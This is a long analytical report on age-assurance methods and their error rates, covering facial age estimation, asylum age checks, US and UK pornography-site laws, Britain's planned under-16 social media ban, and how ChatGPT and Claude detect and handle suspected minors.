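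Critics had objected to the tone since the preliminary report in June. A member of the trial's advisory board resigned over that report in August 2025, according to *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released*, by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA). EFA found significant gaps and margins of error in the final version too. The report did disclose that errors near the age limit were unavoidable, so the criticism that it played down problems applies best to its headlines and the government's account of it.

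### Faces that are rare in the data

The British science department's study found that the main barrier to better accuracy and fairness was a shortage of high-quality, representative photographs, which the market was unlikely to supply on its own. Developers cannot easily collect these photographs because each one must come with the person's verified age, and the most useful faces near the age limit belong to children.

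Facial age estimates are probably among the least accurate for darker-skinned women. NIST does not measure skin tone, which it considers unreliable to extract from photographs, and uses region of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity. Its tests found high errors for East African women but do not show whether skin tone, face shape or too few training pictures is the cause. None of the countries that NIST (2026) lists in its six regions is in the Middle East or Latin America.

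There is much less evidence about people with facial differences or disabilities. NIST's comparisons cover age, sex, region, picture quality and eyeglasses, but not scars, facial paralysis or conditions that change how a face grows. The software may overestimate or underestimate these people's ages. Its errors are larger on webcam pictures in which the head is often turned away, so its estimates are probably worse for people who cannot hold their head or phone steady and for blind people who cannot see whether their face is in the frame.

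An adult with a growth condition who looks 15 might be rejected at any challenge age. A service can help by offering another method from the start instead of only after a failed scan. An earlier photograph taken at a known age can also help, since one Idemia algorithm's average error fell from 3.0 to 2.0 years when it had such a picture. But somebody has to vouch for the photograph's date, so a record is still needed.

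### Can a higher challenge age even things out?

The usual response to differences in error rates between groups is to raise the challenge age until errors are rare in all of them. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom based in the Netherlands, tested this on NIST's data for an algorithm that the German company Cognitec submitted in April 2026. With a challenge age of 18, 16-year-olds from West Africa were more than twice as likely as those from Eastern Europe to pass as adults. With a challenge age of 24, they were more than ten times as likely to pass, although far fewer children in either group did.

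In the bell-curve model, raising the cut-off lets fewer children through in every group but can widen the ratio between groups' error rates. Suppose the software overestimates one group's ages by three years on average and another's not at all. With a cut-off of 18, 63.1% of 16-year-olds in the overestimated group pass as adults, compared with 25.2% in the other, a ratio of 2.5. With a cut-off of 24, 4.8% and 0.4% pass, a ratio of more than 12. The gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to about four, but nearly all the remaining errors are in the overestimated group.

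Raising the challenge age doesn't always widen the ratio between groups' false acceptance rates. Yoti's 2025 algorithm accepted underage girls seven times as often as underage boys at a challenge age of 25, and about five times as often at 28.

In the model, different cut-offs could equalise outcomes between groups. A cut-off of 24 for one group and 27 for the group whose ages are overestimated by three years would accept 0.4% of 16-year-olds in each. But the service would have to know or guess each visitor's ethnicity and sex, which would remove much of the method's privacy and probably break discrimination law.

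Setting a separate cut-off for each group also fails when one group's estimates are more scattered rather than simply too high. If their standard deviation were 4.5 years instead of three, the cut-off would have to be 28 to accept only 0.4% of 16-year-olds. It would then reject 33% of the group's 30-year-olds, compared with 2% in the group with a cut-off of 24. Raising a cut-off accepts fewer children but rejects more adults, while better data can reduce both errors.

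Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that its algorithm had low bias compared with others of similar accuracy, that the causes of the bias were complex and often related to image quality, and that it was diversifying its training data. The comparison may be fair, but the software can still get a child's age wrong.

### Children at the British border

The Home Office chose Cognitec to supply software for asylum cases, is testing it in 2026 and plans to use it at the border in 2027. Many young people arrive without documents, which is when a face scan seems most useful. But here the eligible users are children seeking protection, so an estimate that is too high shuts out a child the rules are meant to help, whereas on a pornography site the same error would let a child in.

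At present, officers treat a person who claims to be a child as a child unless two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" they are significantly over 18. Jha (2026) explains in the legal commentary *Classified Before Heard* that a child wrongly classified as an adult goes into adult accommodation and may face detention. The child has no right of appeal and can challenge the decision only through judicial review.

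Officers already make many such mistakes. Jha cites a charity count of more than 1,300 children wrongly assessed as adults between January 2022 and June 2023. In an official inspector's sample, local authorities later ruled on 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found 22 were children. POST reports a much lower rate for July to December 2025, with 17% of those initially judged adult turning out to be children. The inspector counted only people whose cases reached a local authority, who are the most likely to have been misjudged.

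Adults sometimes claim to be children, and placing them in children's homes or schools puts others at risk. The Home Office argues that the software is faster and far cheaper than X-rays or MRI scans, that it lets officers test their judgement, and that an officer will always make the decision. It told Lighthouse Reports that when someone's age is uncertain, officers will treat them as a child until a further assessment, and that it has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the trials.

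Its own tests are reason for caution. Lighthouse Reports obtained an internal evaluation from April 2025 in which officials ran seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly visa and residence-permit photographs. On average, the best algorithm estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. Its average error for girls from sub-Saharan Africa was 4.6 years. Sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group of asylum seekers whose age officials questioned in 2025. The evaluation also covered about 500 people photographed on first contact, whose pictures were routinely worse than later ones of the same people.

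In the bell-curve model, an average error of 4.6 years means about 6% of 16-year-olds would appear to be 25 or older. The true share could well be higher, because the evaluation found a systematic overestimate, which the model does not include.

Lighthouse Reports also found that Cognitec's newer algorithm judged more than two thirds of 16-year-olds to be adults on NIST's border photographs, and more than a third on the better-quality immigration-office photographs. Jha attributes the two-thirds figure to the leaked evaluation, but the journalists calculated it from NIST's data. The figure is for a cut-off of exactly 18, and adding a margin would reduce it greatly. The Home Office says its software can allow a margin like the one officers use.

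Letting officers decide protects children only if the software corrects the officers' mistakes. Both rely on appearance, so when a child looks 20 to two officers, the software will often estimate a similar age, which would make a wrong decision seem better supported. Jha adds that calling the tool "assistive" exempts it from most of the rules for high-risk AI, although it influences a decision usually made before the young person has seen a lawyer.

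Sixty-three organisations asked the minister to halt the plan, in a letter published as Human Rights Watch's *UK Home Office Should Halt AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum* (2026). The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium set conditions in case the plan goes ahead. According to EIN, an immigration-law information service, these include independent validation and a rule that an age estimate must never be the sole or decisive basis for treating a young person as an adult.

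The main claim for the software is that it would catch errors officers miss. A low average error on visa photographs cannot show this, but the Home Office could test it before 2027. It has photographs of people whom officers classified as adults and local authorities later found to be children. The test is whether the software, with its margin, would have placed most of them below the cut-off.

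## Age checks on adult websites in the United States and Britain

Britain lets adult sites use any age check that works well enough, while American state laws specify which evidence sites can accept. Visitors to a sample of British pornography sites used a face scan for 68% of the age checks they completed between July and November 2025, according to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator. The Texas law does not list face scans among its accepted methods. Some of the largest sites have responded to the state laws by blocking everyone in those states.

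### What the American laws accept

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) counts 25 American states that have passed age-verification laws for pornography sites since 2023, most of them closely modelled on Louisiana's. The laws do not cover social media that carry some pornography. A pornography site must check ages itself or hire a company to do it, or risk large fines.

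The Texas law covers sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. A visitor may show a digital or physical government ID, or the site may rely on "transactional data", such as records of a mortgage, a job or a course of study. These records help a homeowner who has lost her driving licence, but do little for someone who rents, works for cash and has no licence.

Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors in most of the states with such laws. Of these states, it stayed open only in Louisiana, where an outside company checks ages, and Ohio, where it says the law does not apply to it. XVideos and XNXX, the next largest, stayed open without checking ages. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pornhub wanted to lead the industry's legal fight and avoid another scandal, and that the Czech owner of the other two sites relied on foreign companies being hard to sue.

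In states where Pornhub has blocked access, a fallback way of proving age cannot help adults reach the site, because it offers no age check there. Even adults with a passport, a driving licence and a credit card are blocked.

### The Supreme Court on the burden on adults

The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, challenged the Texas law. In 1997, the Supreme Court had struck down an attempt to keep indecent material from children online, but in June 2025 it upheld the Texas law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

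The justices disagreed about how closely courts should examine a law that makes it harder for adults to see material they have a constitutional right to see. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that it chose the least restrictive way to reach a compelling goal, and few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must serve an important goal without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

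Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that the Constitution does not protect children's access to material that is obscene for children, so a state may forbid it. The state may also enforce that ban by ordinary means, such as asking for proof of age, as it does for alcohol, tobacco and guns. Adults therefore have no right to avoid the age check, and the burden on them is incidental to a rule aimed at children. Texas did not have to use a less restrictive method, such as filtering software on children's devices.

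Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by two colleagues. She thought the law burdened adults directly because it singled out speech by its content. She would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive method would work as well, though she acknowledged that it might succeed. She also rejected the comparison with a club that checks ID at the door, because a website visitor gives information about herself and her tastes to a company that could sell it or lose it to hackers.

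The comparison with shops also fails for people without documents. A 60-year-old with no ID can usually buy beer, because the cashier can see that she is old enough. The nearest online equivalent is a face scan, which the Texas law does not list as a way to verify age. The law therefore burdens adults without documents most.

### How many American adults lack a document

Most American figures on missing ID come from research on voting rules. In a 2023 survey by the University of Maryland's Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement, 9% of adult citizens, or nearly 21 million people, had no current driving licence. The share was 18% among Black citizens, 15% among Hispanic citizens, 13% among Asian and Pacific Islander citizens and 5% among white citizens. Most people without a licence had another government photo ID, such as a passport or a state identity card. Just over 1% of adult citizens,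 about 2.6 million people, had none.

An older telephone survey, commissioned in 2006 by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, found a much larger gap. It reported that 11% of the 987 adult citizens polled had no current government photo ID. The share was 25% among Black citizens, 8% among white citizens and at least 15% among people earning less than $35,000 a year. The newer survey is a better guide to the overall level, because the older one is two decades old and its small sample makes the figures for smaller groups rough. But both found that Black citizens were about three times as likely as white citizens to lack the ID each survey asked about.

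Based on these figures, about 99% of adult citizens have the ID needed for a site that accepts every kind of photo ID, and 91% have the ID needed for one that can read only driving licences. Both percentages are probably too high for the whole adult population, because the surveys left out immigrants without citizenship. Disabled people who cannot drive have to apply for a separate state card, and some need another person to take them to the office.

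### What people did when sites blocked their state

Brown and colleagues studied the blocks using 2022 to 2024 browsing records from about 550,000 Americans who let the research company Comscore track their computers or phones. Comscore knows roughly where each participant lives, so the researchers could still see visits made through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

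Because the states' laws took effect at different times, the researchers could compare devices in each newly blocked state with devices in states that Pornhub had not blocked, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after it. Pornhub use had followed parallel trends in both groups before the block, so the later gap between them is good evidence of the block's effect.

Time on Pornhub fell by 54% and stayed down, while time on all adult sites together fell by only 8%. The researchers then broke down what happened to the time people had previously spent on the 25 most popular adult sites.

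| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Hours out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 2.29 | about 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, which the researchers attribute to VPNs | 1.41 | about 30 |
| Moved from restricted to unrestricted sites | 0.49 | about 10 |
| Stopped | 0.49 | about 10 |

These results come from sites that blocked everyone, so the 10 hours that stopped do not show how many adults lacked an ID document or refused to show one. They are also not an exclusion rate, because they measure time rather than people. Comscore's panel contains only adults, so most of the lost time probably belonged to people the laws were not meant to stop, although some children may have been using a parent's computer.

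The figure for VPNs is probably too high. The researchers did not observe VPN use directly, and counted all the time that people in affected states still spent on restricted sites as circumvention. This is reasonable for Pornhub, which admitted almost nobody there, but by subtraction Pornhub accounts for only about 14 of the 30 hours. The other 16 went to sites that the researchers classified as complying with the laws, and some of these let adults in after an age check. The researchers expected such lawful visits to be negligible because Pornhub dominated this group of sites, but by their own figures it accounted for only 59% of the time spent on them. They also classified sites partly by which ones were closed in May 2026, more than a year after the browsing records end, so some may still have been open during the study.

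The panel also differs from the public. Computers make up 87% of its devices, while Pornhub says 92% of its American visits come from phones. Comscore cannot record private browsing, and 52% of the British pornography users Ofcom surveyed said they always use it. People who hide their browsing may respond to a block differently from people who let a company record it.

The records also end six months before the Supreme Court's ruling. Unrestricted sites faced little legal risk then, but Florida and other states have since sued XVideos and XNXX. If these sites close or add checks, the 50 hours that people spent on unrestricted sites will be the first part of the split to change.

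Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied the same laws through Google searches. They compared each state that had a law with a mix of states that didn't, weighted to match the state's earlier searches. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest complying site were 51% lower than in the comparison mix. Searches were 48.1% higher for a large site that ignored the laws and 23.6% higher for VPN services.

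The fall of 51% is close to the 54% drop in time on Pornhub, which makes both results more credible. The rise and the fall do not cancel out, because the two sites started from different numbers of searches. Google also judges location from the internet connection, so a Texan who searches through a VPN server in another state is not counted in the Texas figures, which would make the fall look larger than it was. Somebody who searches for a VPN may not have used one.

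### Britain's menu of methods

Britain's Online Safety Act requires pornography sites to use age checks that are "highly effective" at telling whether a visitor is a child. The duty took effect in January 2025 for sites that publish their own pornography and in July 2025 for sites where users upload it. Ofcom, the regulator, judges a method by its technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. It lists seven methods that can meet the standard and allows others that are equally effective, but asking visitors to state their age cannot qualify.

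For its July 2026 report, Ofcom ordered 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services to hand over data. These 32 services completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, up from 3 million in the previous six months. The sample is not representative, and some December figures were missing, so the national total is certainly higher.

| Method | Share of the 32 services offering it | Share of users it found to be adults | What an adult needs |
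|---|---|---|---|
| Facial age estimation | 91% | 58% | A camera and a face that looks old enough |
| Photo ID matching | 84% | 73% | An accepted document and a camera |
| Digital identity service | 38% | 51% | An account with the service |
| Credit card | 34% | 40% | A credit card, not a debit card |
| Email-based estimation | 22% | 56% | An address known to banks, utilities or similar firms |
| Mobile operator | 9% | 44% | A phone account that the operator treats as an adult's |
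| Open banking | 6% | 96% | A bank account and online access to it |

The pornography services offered three methods on average, so an adult without a passport could usually try another one. When one provider offered five methods and no face scan, visitors used email-based estimation for 55% of their checks and checks through their mobile operator for 24%, neither of which requires a document or a photograph. The companies paid a median of about 6 pence per check, so cost alone does not explain why a large site would offer only one method.

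Visitors mostly use the big sites. By June 2026, all of the ten most popular pornography sites had age checks, as did 64 of the top 100. Another ten of the 100 blocked British visitors, and the other 26 were open to everyone, including children.

Pornhub has since moved closer to its American policy. It stopped accepting new registrations in Britain on 2 February 2026, so adults who had no account by then presumably have no way to prove their age there, whatever methods the law allows.

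### Failed checks

On average, the British services judged 57.8% of the people who completed a check between July and November 2025 to be adults. The average was 65% for pornography services, with individual services ranging from 44% to 96%. It was 70% for dating services and 83% for social media services that ask for a check before showing certain content.

The other 42% include children whom the check rightly stopped, adults who look young, and adults who entered a debit card where the site required a credit card. Ofcom could not tell how many of them later passed by another method. A false rejection rate cannot be calculated because the services do not know how old the rejected people were.

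The differences between methods are hard to interpret for the same reason. Open banking may have the highest pass rate because the people who choose it already know that their bank will confirm their age. Teenagers have little reason to try it, and adults who distrust logging in to a bank from a pornography site don't try it either, so they aren't counted as failures.

The face scans were more lenient than those in the standard American tests. Of the 29 services that used them, 19 set a challenge age, most often 21. In the bell-curve model of facial age estimation, a challenge age of 21 rejects 37% of 22-year-olds and admits 4.8% of 16-year-olds, while a challenge age of 25 rejects 84% and admits 0.13%.

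Successful appeals would give a minimum count of false rejections by age checks, but only six of the 32 services told Ofcom how many appeals they had upheld, and many had no appeals process. At two services, some users could only retry the method that had failed.

The evidence on fairness is weak too. Sixteen services mentioned testing their checks on different demographic groups, but only two gave accuracy figures for each group. Several relied on their vendor's tests without knowing whose faces the vendor had used or whether those people resembled British users. Ofcom said it was concerned about this.

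Fourteen services said their checks worked with accessibility tools such as screen readers. One had paid for an outside audit and changed its process afterwards. Five offered only one method, so a user who cannot complete it has no alternative. These are the companies' own descriptions. Success rates for blind users would be far more informative, and researchers have measured such rates for CAPTCHAs since 2009.

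### Adults who stayed away

According to Ofcom's report, one pornography provider stopped offering digital identity services for age checks after a week because the process was long and users were abandoning it. Only 2% of completed checks on the pornography services used this method, although 12 of the 19 services offered it at some point.

Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after July 2025. The fall was at sites that had introduced checks, while total visits to sites without checks stayed broadly stable. Ten of 17 sites without checks that Ofcom tracked gained visitors, with increases of between 8% and 365%, and the largest percentage increases were at sites that had been tiny. Since January 2026, the number of top-100 sites with checks has been falling because sites without checks have displaced some of them.

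The one-third fall in visits does not mean that a third of adults lost access, because the data count a person once for every site visited in a day. A man who used to visit five sites a day and now proves his age on two of them counts as three lost visitors, although he has all the access he wants. The data also miss people who were already connected to a VPN when they reached a site. Estimated daily users of VPN apps in Britain rose from 1.2 million before the checks to 2.2 million by spring 2026, but nobody knows how many of the new users wanted to avoid an age check.

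In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 47% of adults said they were watching less pornography since the checks began. They may have been locked out, found the checks inconvenient or been happy to cut down.

Ofcom's survey of pornography users suggests that many were unwilling to complete age checks. About eight in ten felt uncomfortable using a credit card to prove their age. Among current users who had chosen not to complete a check, 96% gave at least one reason to do with personal data. Among former users who did not plan to return because of concerns about proving their age, 75% worried that their personal information would not be protected. A site can reduce some of this reluctance by offering a method that reveals less, so the range of methods matters even for adults who have all the necessary documents.

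### What changed for children

Ofcom also used software to record the browsing of 701 children aged 8 to 14, each for 28 days, between October 2025 and March 2026. During that time, 8% visited a pornography site. Half of them visited only sites with age checks. The other half, about 28 children, visited sites where pornography was openly accessible.

About 65% of visits lasted less than ten seconds and 87% less than 30. Many of these may have ended at an age check or a closed page, but the recording does not show what was on the screen. A child making quick visits may also have been moving from site to site looking for an open one.

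The study can directly compare behaviour before and after the checks for only five children, who visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more pornography sites than before. One 14-year-old boy had used only Pornhub in the first round and visited 25 sites in the second. Search engines help children find these sites. In May 2026, a third of Google's first-page results for general pornography searches led to sites without protections.

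Few children reported evading the checks. In a survey of 11- to 17-year-olds in March 2026, 5% said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people. Others may have been reluctant to admit it. About one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on dating services in December 2025, although those services had checks. The services have since begun adding challenge ages and tests to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera.

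### The case for friction

Supporters of age checks can accept nearly all of this evidence. They need a check to stop only a ten-year-old who has clicked on a link or is idly curious, even if a determined 16-year-old gets past it. A young child asked for a face scan will often close the page. This could matter for many children, since more than half of those in American survey data that Brown and colleagues cite report having seen pornography before the age of 13.

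British figures on VPNs fit this argument. In Ofcom's survey, 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds had used a VPN for any purpose in the previous six months, compared with 31% of 16- and 17-year-olds. Younger children are less likely to know a way round the checks. Age limits on alcohol also fail to stop many teenagers, but few people conclude that shops should sell alcohol to children.

The argument is persuasive, but the evidence is still incomplete. Ofcom has no large before-and-after comparison of young children's visits to pornography sites. It found that the share of children who came across harmful content of any kind online had not changed. The American study had no data on minors, and its indirect evidence is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop using adult sites than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But use fell more on computers in homes with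 children than in homes without, which may mean that some children stopped.

Making pornography harder for children to reach is a better argument for British-style age checks than for blocking whole states. Either measure stops a ten-year-old at Pornhub's home page. The only additional children a statewide block stops are those who would have passed the check, and it also shuts out every adult who would have passed. Those adults then have a reason to look for the unchecked sites that children can use.

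### Proving that you are 16

Britain plans to ban under-16s from many social media services in 2027. In June 2026 the technology ministry, DSIT, asked the regulator, Ofcom, what a highly effective age check at 16 would involve. Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) on 29 October. It backs facial age estimation, banking checks, digital identity services and photo ID, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*.

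The list is shorter than the one for adults because several adult methods depend on things teenagers do not have. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) had already noted that credit card checks will not work for 16- and 17-year-olds. Ofcom also ruled out enforcing the ban with age inference, in which software guesses a user's age from behaviour, because a child has to use the service for a while before the software can guess.

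Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK social media ban* that many adults will also have to prove their age. They can use the methods on the longer adult list, and some may avoid a new check if the platform already holds reliable evidence of their age. The people most at risk of exclusion are therefore 16- and 17-year-olds, who have the right to use social media but few ways to prove they are old enough.

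About 150,000 of them have neither a passport nor a driving licence, according to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), a summary on a VPN-comparison site. Slashdot's *UK Social Media Ban May Lock Out More Than 100,000 Teens* (2026) relays a Guardian report that more than 100,000 could lose access at first.

A face scan will not help most of them, because Ofcom suggests a challenge age here too. Anyone who looks close to 16 would need a second check, which usually means the photo ID these teenagers lack.

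Bank checks could help many more, since about 90% of 16- and 17-year-olds have a bank account. If lacking an account were unrelated to lacking a document, only about 15,000 of the 150,000 would lack both. The number could be many times higher if the same teenagers tend to lack both. The benefit also depends on platforms offering the method, and only two of the 32 services in Ofcom's July sample offered open banking.

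The government could also help teenagers get documents before the ban starts. A provisional driving licence is the obvious choice, but applicants have to prove their identity, usually with a passport or birth certificate. The fee and paperwork are minor obstacles for teenagers whose parents have the family's documents at hand.

Children in care often don't have their identity documents to hand. They may have moved several times, a parent they no longer see may hold their birth certificate, and they may need a council official to sign a form. *Age assurance technologies and inclusion considerations*, research for the British government, concluded that combining several methods may be the best way to include as many children and young people as possible. For a 16-year-old in care, the most useful addition would be someone who can vouch for her, such as her social worker, who already knows her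 date of birth from official records. A digital identity service could accept the social worker's confirmation in place of a passport, but this would help her only if the platforms she uses accepted that service.

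## Age prediction in ChatGPT and age checks on Claude

OpenAI predicts ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour, a method Ofcom ruled out for Britain's under-16 ban. Anthropic also looks for signs that a Claude account belongs to a minor. Nobody has to show a face or a document at this stage, so adults are affected only if they are misclassified as minors. ChatGPT then moves them to a restricted version for teenagers, while Claude disables their accounts until they prove their age.

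### How ChatGPT guesses

ChatGPT automatically gives the teen version to users whose stated date of birth makes them under 18. For everyone else, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, software predicts age from the general topics a user discusses, the times of day she uses ChatGPT, how she uses it and how long the account has existed. The software also considers her stated age but can override it. Predictions can change, so an adult who has long had the full version may be moved to the teen one.

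None of these signals is direct evidence of age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* suggests that the people most likely to be misjudged are those who have new accounts, use ChatGPT late at night or ask about subjects that interest teenagers. A teacher who asks about algebra homework every afternoon in term time probably uses ChatGPT in much the same way as her pupils.

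OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), which announced the worldwide rollout in January, adds that the company applies the safer setting when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information.

Since 18 August 2026 that setting has been ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI enrols every user it detects as under 18, and that the chatbot is not allowed to use romantic language with them or imply that it has feelings. It is the same chatbot with different settings, filters and prompts. It reduces gore, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. It may remind users to take breaks, and it shows no advertisements. The account stays open, and the user can still ask questions, write and study.

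### Appealing through Persona

When the software moves an adult to the teen version, she gets an email and a prompt to verify her age. If she accepts, an outside company, Persona, checks her age. Depending on her country, it may ask for a live selfie, a photograph of a government ID, or, as in Italy, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once she passes, OpenAI stops running age prediction on her account.

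In January OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in the teen version would always have a quick way to restore full access with a selfie. Its current rules are narrower. Adults can verify their age at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the full version. Other users have to check whether their account offers verification, and some accounts don't. OpenAI has also acknowledged a fault in its phone apps that shows the "Verify age" option to people who can't use it. Adults who were in the teen version from the start, perhaps because they mistyped their birth year, are the most likely to be stuck.

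Someone whose computer has no camera can use another device. Someone who cannot take a selfie at all needs a government ID, but OpenAI also says the ID check matches the ID photo to a selfie, and it does not explain how this works for people who cannot take one. Persona accepts residency permits and employment authorisation cards as well as passports and driving licences, which helps migrants. A person with neither a camera nor an accepted ID stays in the teen version.

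The adults most likely to need the appeal may also be the least likely to pass its selfie check. Nineteen-year-old students share topics and habits with 17-year-olds, and face scans with a challenge age reject most people that young, so for them the appeal is in practice a document check.

### Claude closes the account

Claude is only for adults, and users confirm that they are 18 or over when they sign up. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag users who seemed younger and automatically deactivate their accounts, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the notification email links to an age check by Yoti, whose face-scanning software NIST has tested, and Anthropic reinstates the account if the user passes.

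| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 13 | 18 |
| After a flag | Teen version, account stays open | Account disabled |
| Ways to prove age | Selfie, government ID or both, depending on the country | Face scan, ID or Yoti's identity app, as the user prefers |
| What the company receives | Date of birth or age estimate | Pass or fail |
| When the vendor deletes images | Within seven days | As soon as it has checked the age |
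| An adult who cannot pass | Keeps the teen version | Has no access |

Claude's check is better designed than ChatGPT's because it offers a choice of methods from the start and gives the company less data, but users who fail it face much worse consequences.

Seamus (2026), in *Help with age verification*, a thread on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, describes how long it can take to regain access to an account. Anthropic paused Seamus's account in early May because of signs that a child was using it. The face scan failed every time, and Seamus did not yet have an ID. The account held months of chats and saved memories that Seamus could not export without logging in.

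Seamus had regained access to Claude by 22 November. Yoti's app offered a test that involved saying three words, which the phone's screen reader could read out, but the app still produced no age estimate. Seamus then had to photograph a state ID and, finally, use the phone to scan a code on a second screen, which required some usable sight and a school laptop. The notice had warned that appeals would close after 28 days, but Anthropic evidently did not enforce the deadline in this case.

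This is one person's account, and it does not give an age. Seamus lives in a school dormitory and may have turned 18 between May and November, so the flag may have been correct. An adult with the same eyesight and no ID would have faced the same obstacles.

An app store's age record can also lock a user out of the Claude app, without any guess by Anthropic. New laws in some American states require app stores to verify users' ages and pass the result to app developers. If the store lists a user as under 18, the Claude app refuses her access. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the company cannot correct the record, so she has to ask Apple or Google. If she belongs to a family group, the parent who set up her account may need to change it.

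### What anyone knows about the error rates

The only figure for ChatGPT's age-prediction errors comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The newspaper estimated that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would give about 12 million of them the adult version. OpenAI had planned to let adults have erotic conversations, which would have made these errors more serious, but it postponed the feature indefinitely in March.

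Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media and technology for families, tested the same kind of error in the autumn. Its testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that none of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The accounts had little history, which is much of what the software uses, so the result might differ for a real teenager's account. But under OpenAI's rule for incomplete information, accounts like these should have been among the first to get the safer setting.

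The only evidence about adults wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen version is complaints, which show that the error happens but not how often. TechRadar reported that more than a few adult subscribers had been placed there, including some long-standing customers on the expensive Pro plan.

OpenAI has published the kinds of signals it uses, its rule for doubtful cases, the name of its vendor and how long the vendor keeps images. Its announcement and help page don't say how often the software mistakes adults for minors or minors for adults, how many adults it has flagged, or how many have won an appeal. Anthropic's help pages don't give these figures either. Both companies could easily count the flagged users who later proved they were adults. That would give a minimum number of wrongly flagged adults, because it would leave out those who could not or would not verify. One user quoted by TechRadar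 promised to cancel the subscription and delete the account if OpenAI ever asked for a selfie. Others may not mind the teen version, or may never notice it.

### Why a low error rate can still catch many adults

Most ChatGPT users are adults, so a small error rate among adults produces a large number of mistakes. If *A* is the number of adults, *M* the number of minors, *f* the share of adults whom the software wrongly flags and *d* the share of minors it correctly flags, then

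share of flagged users who are adults = *fA* / (*fA* + *dM*)

OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users in September 2026. Combined with the Journal's older estimate of minors, this gives roughly 900 million adults and 100 million minors. Here *d* is 88%, which is 100% minus the reported 12%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows *f*, so the table shows results for several values.

The last column accounts for teenagers who gave their true age at sign-up, whom the software does not need to detect. For illustration, it assumes that 60 million of the 100 million did so.

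| Adults wrongly flagged | Number of adults | Adults as a share of everyone flagged | The same share if only 40 million minors need detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5 million | 5% | 11% |
| 1% | 9 million | 9% | 20% |
| 2% | 18 million | 17% | 34% |
| 5% | 45 million | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 90 million | 51% | 72% |

If the software classified 98% of adults correctly, it would still put 18 million adults in the teen version, and they would make up a third of the people flagged in the last column. The second scenario may also overstate the software's accuracy. If the reported 12% covered all minors, including those who gave their real age, the software would miss 12 million, or 30% of the 40 million it had to find.

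Adults will make up a larger share of the people flagged on a service that bans minors, because fewer of its users will be minors. Suppose that 2% of Claude's users are under 18 and the software flags 88% of them and 1% of adults. Among a million users, it would disable the accounts of 17,600 minors and 9,800 adults, so more than a third of the people locked out would be adults. To bring that share down to about 5%, the software would have to wrongly flag only one adult in a thousand.

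### The case for the safer setting

OpenAI's policy treats putting a teenager in the adult version of ChatGPT as a worse mistake than putting an adult in the teen version. An adult in the teen version loses some features and can usually get them back with a selfie, while a vulnerable 14-year-old in the adult version might come to lasting harm. OpenAI can also correct its mistakes about adults more easily, because they have a reason to complain, while teenagers who get the adult version have every reason to keep quiet.

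Let *a* be the harm of wrongly flagging an adult and *m* the harm of missing a minor, in whatever units the company uses to compare them. Flagging an account does more good than harm when the probability that its user is a minor exceeds *a* / (*a* + *m*). If missing a minor is nine times as bad as wrongly flagging an adult, this threshold is 10%, and the company should flag every account above it, even though about nine in ten of those just above it would belong to adults.

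The same reasoning supports a much higher threshold for Claude. If losing the whole account is as bad for an adult as slipping through is for a minor, the threshold is 50%. Anthropic has not disclosed how sure it needs to be that a user is a minor. It has reasons to be strict, since it has no teen version to move people to and does not present Claude as suitable for children. But it could take a milder first step by letting flagged users keep reading and exporting their chats while they look for a document.

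The argument is weakest where it assumes that adults misclassified as minors can easily correct the mistake. That holds for a 40-year-old with a recent phone, but much less so for a 19-year-old without an ID or someone whose account does not offer verification.

### California and Florida

On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 bills on children's online safety. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the one on chatbots. The chatbot bill is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI and Common Sense Media had earlier proposed a ballot measure on the same subject, but dropped it after other child-safety groups objected to bypassing the legislature, according to a California Assembly committee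 analysis.

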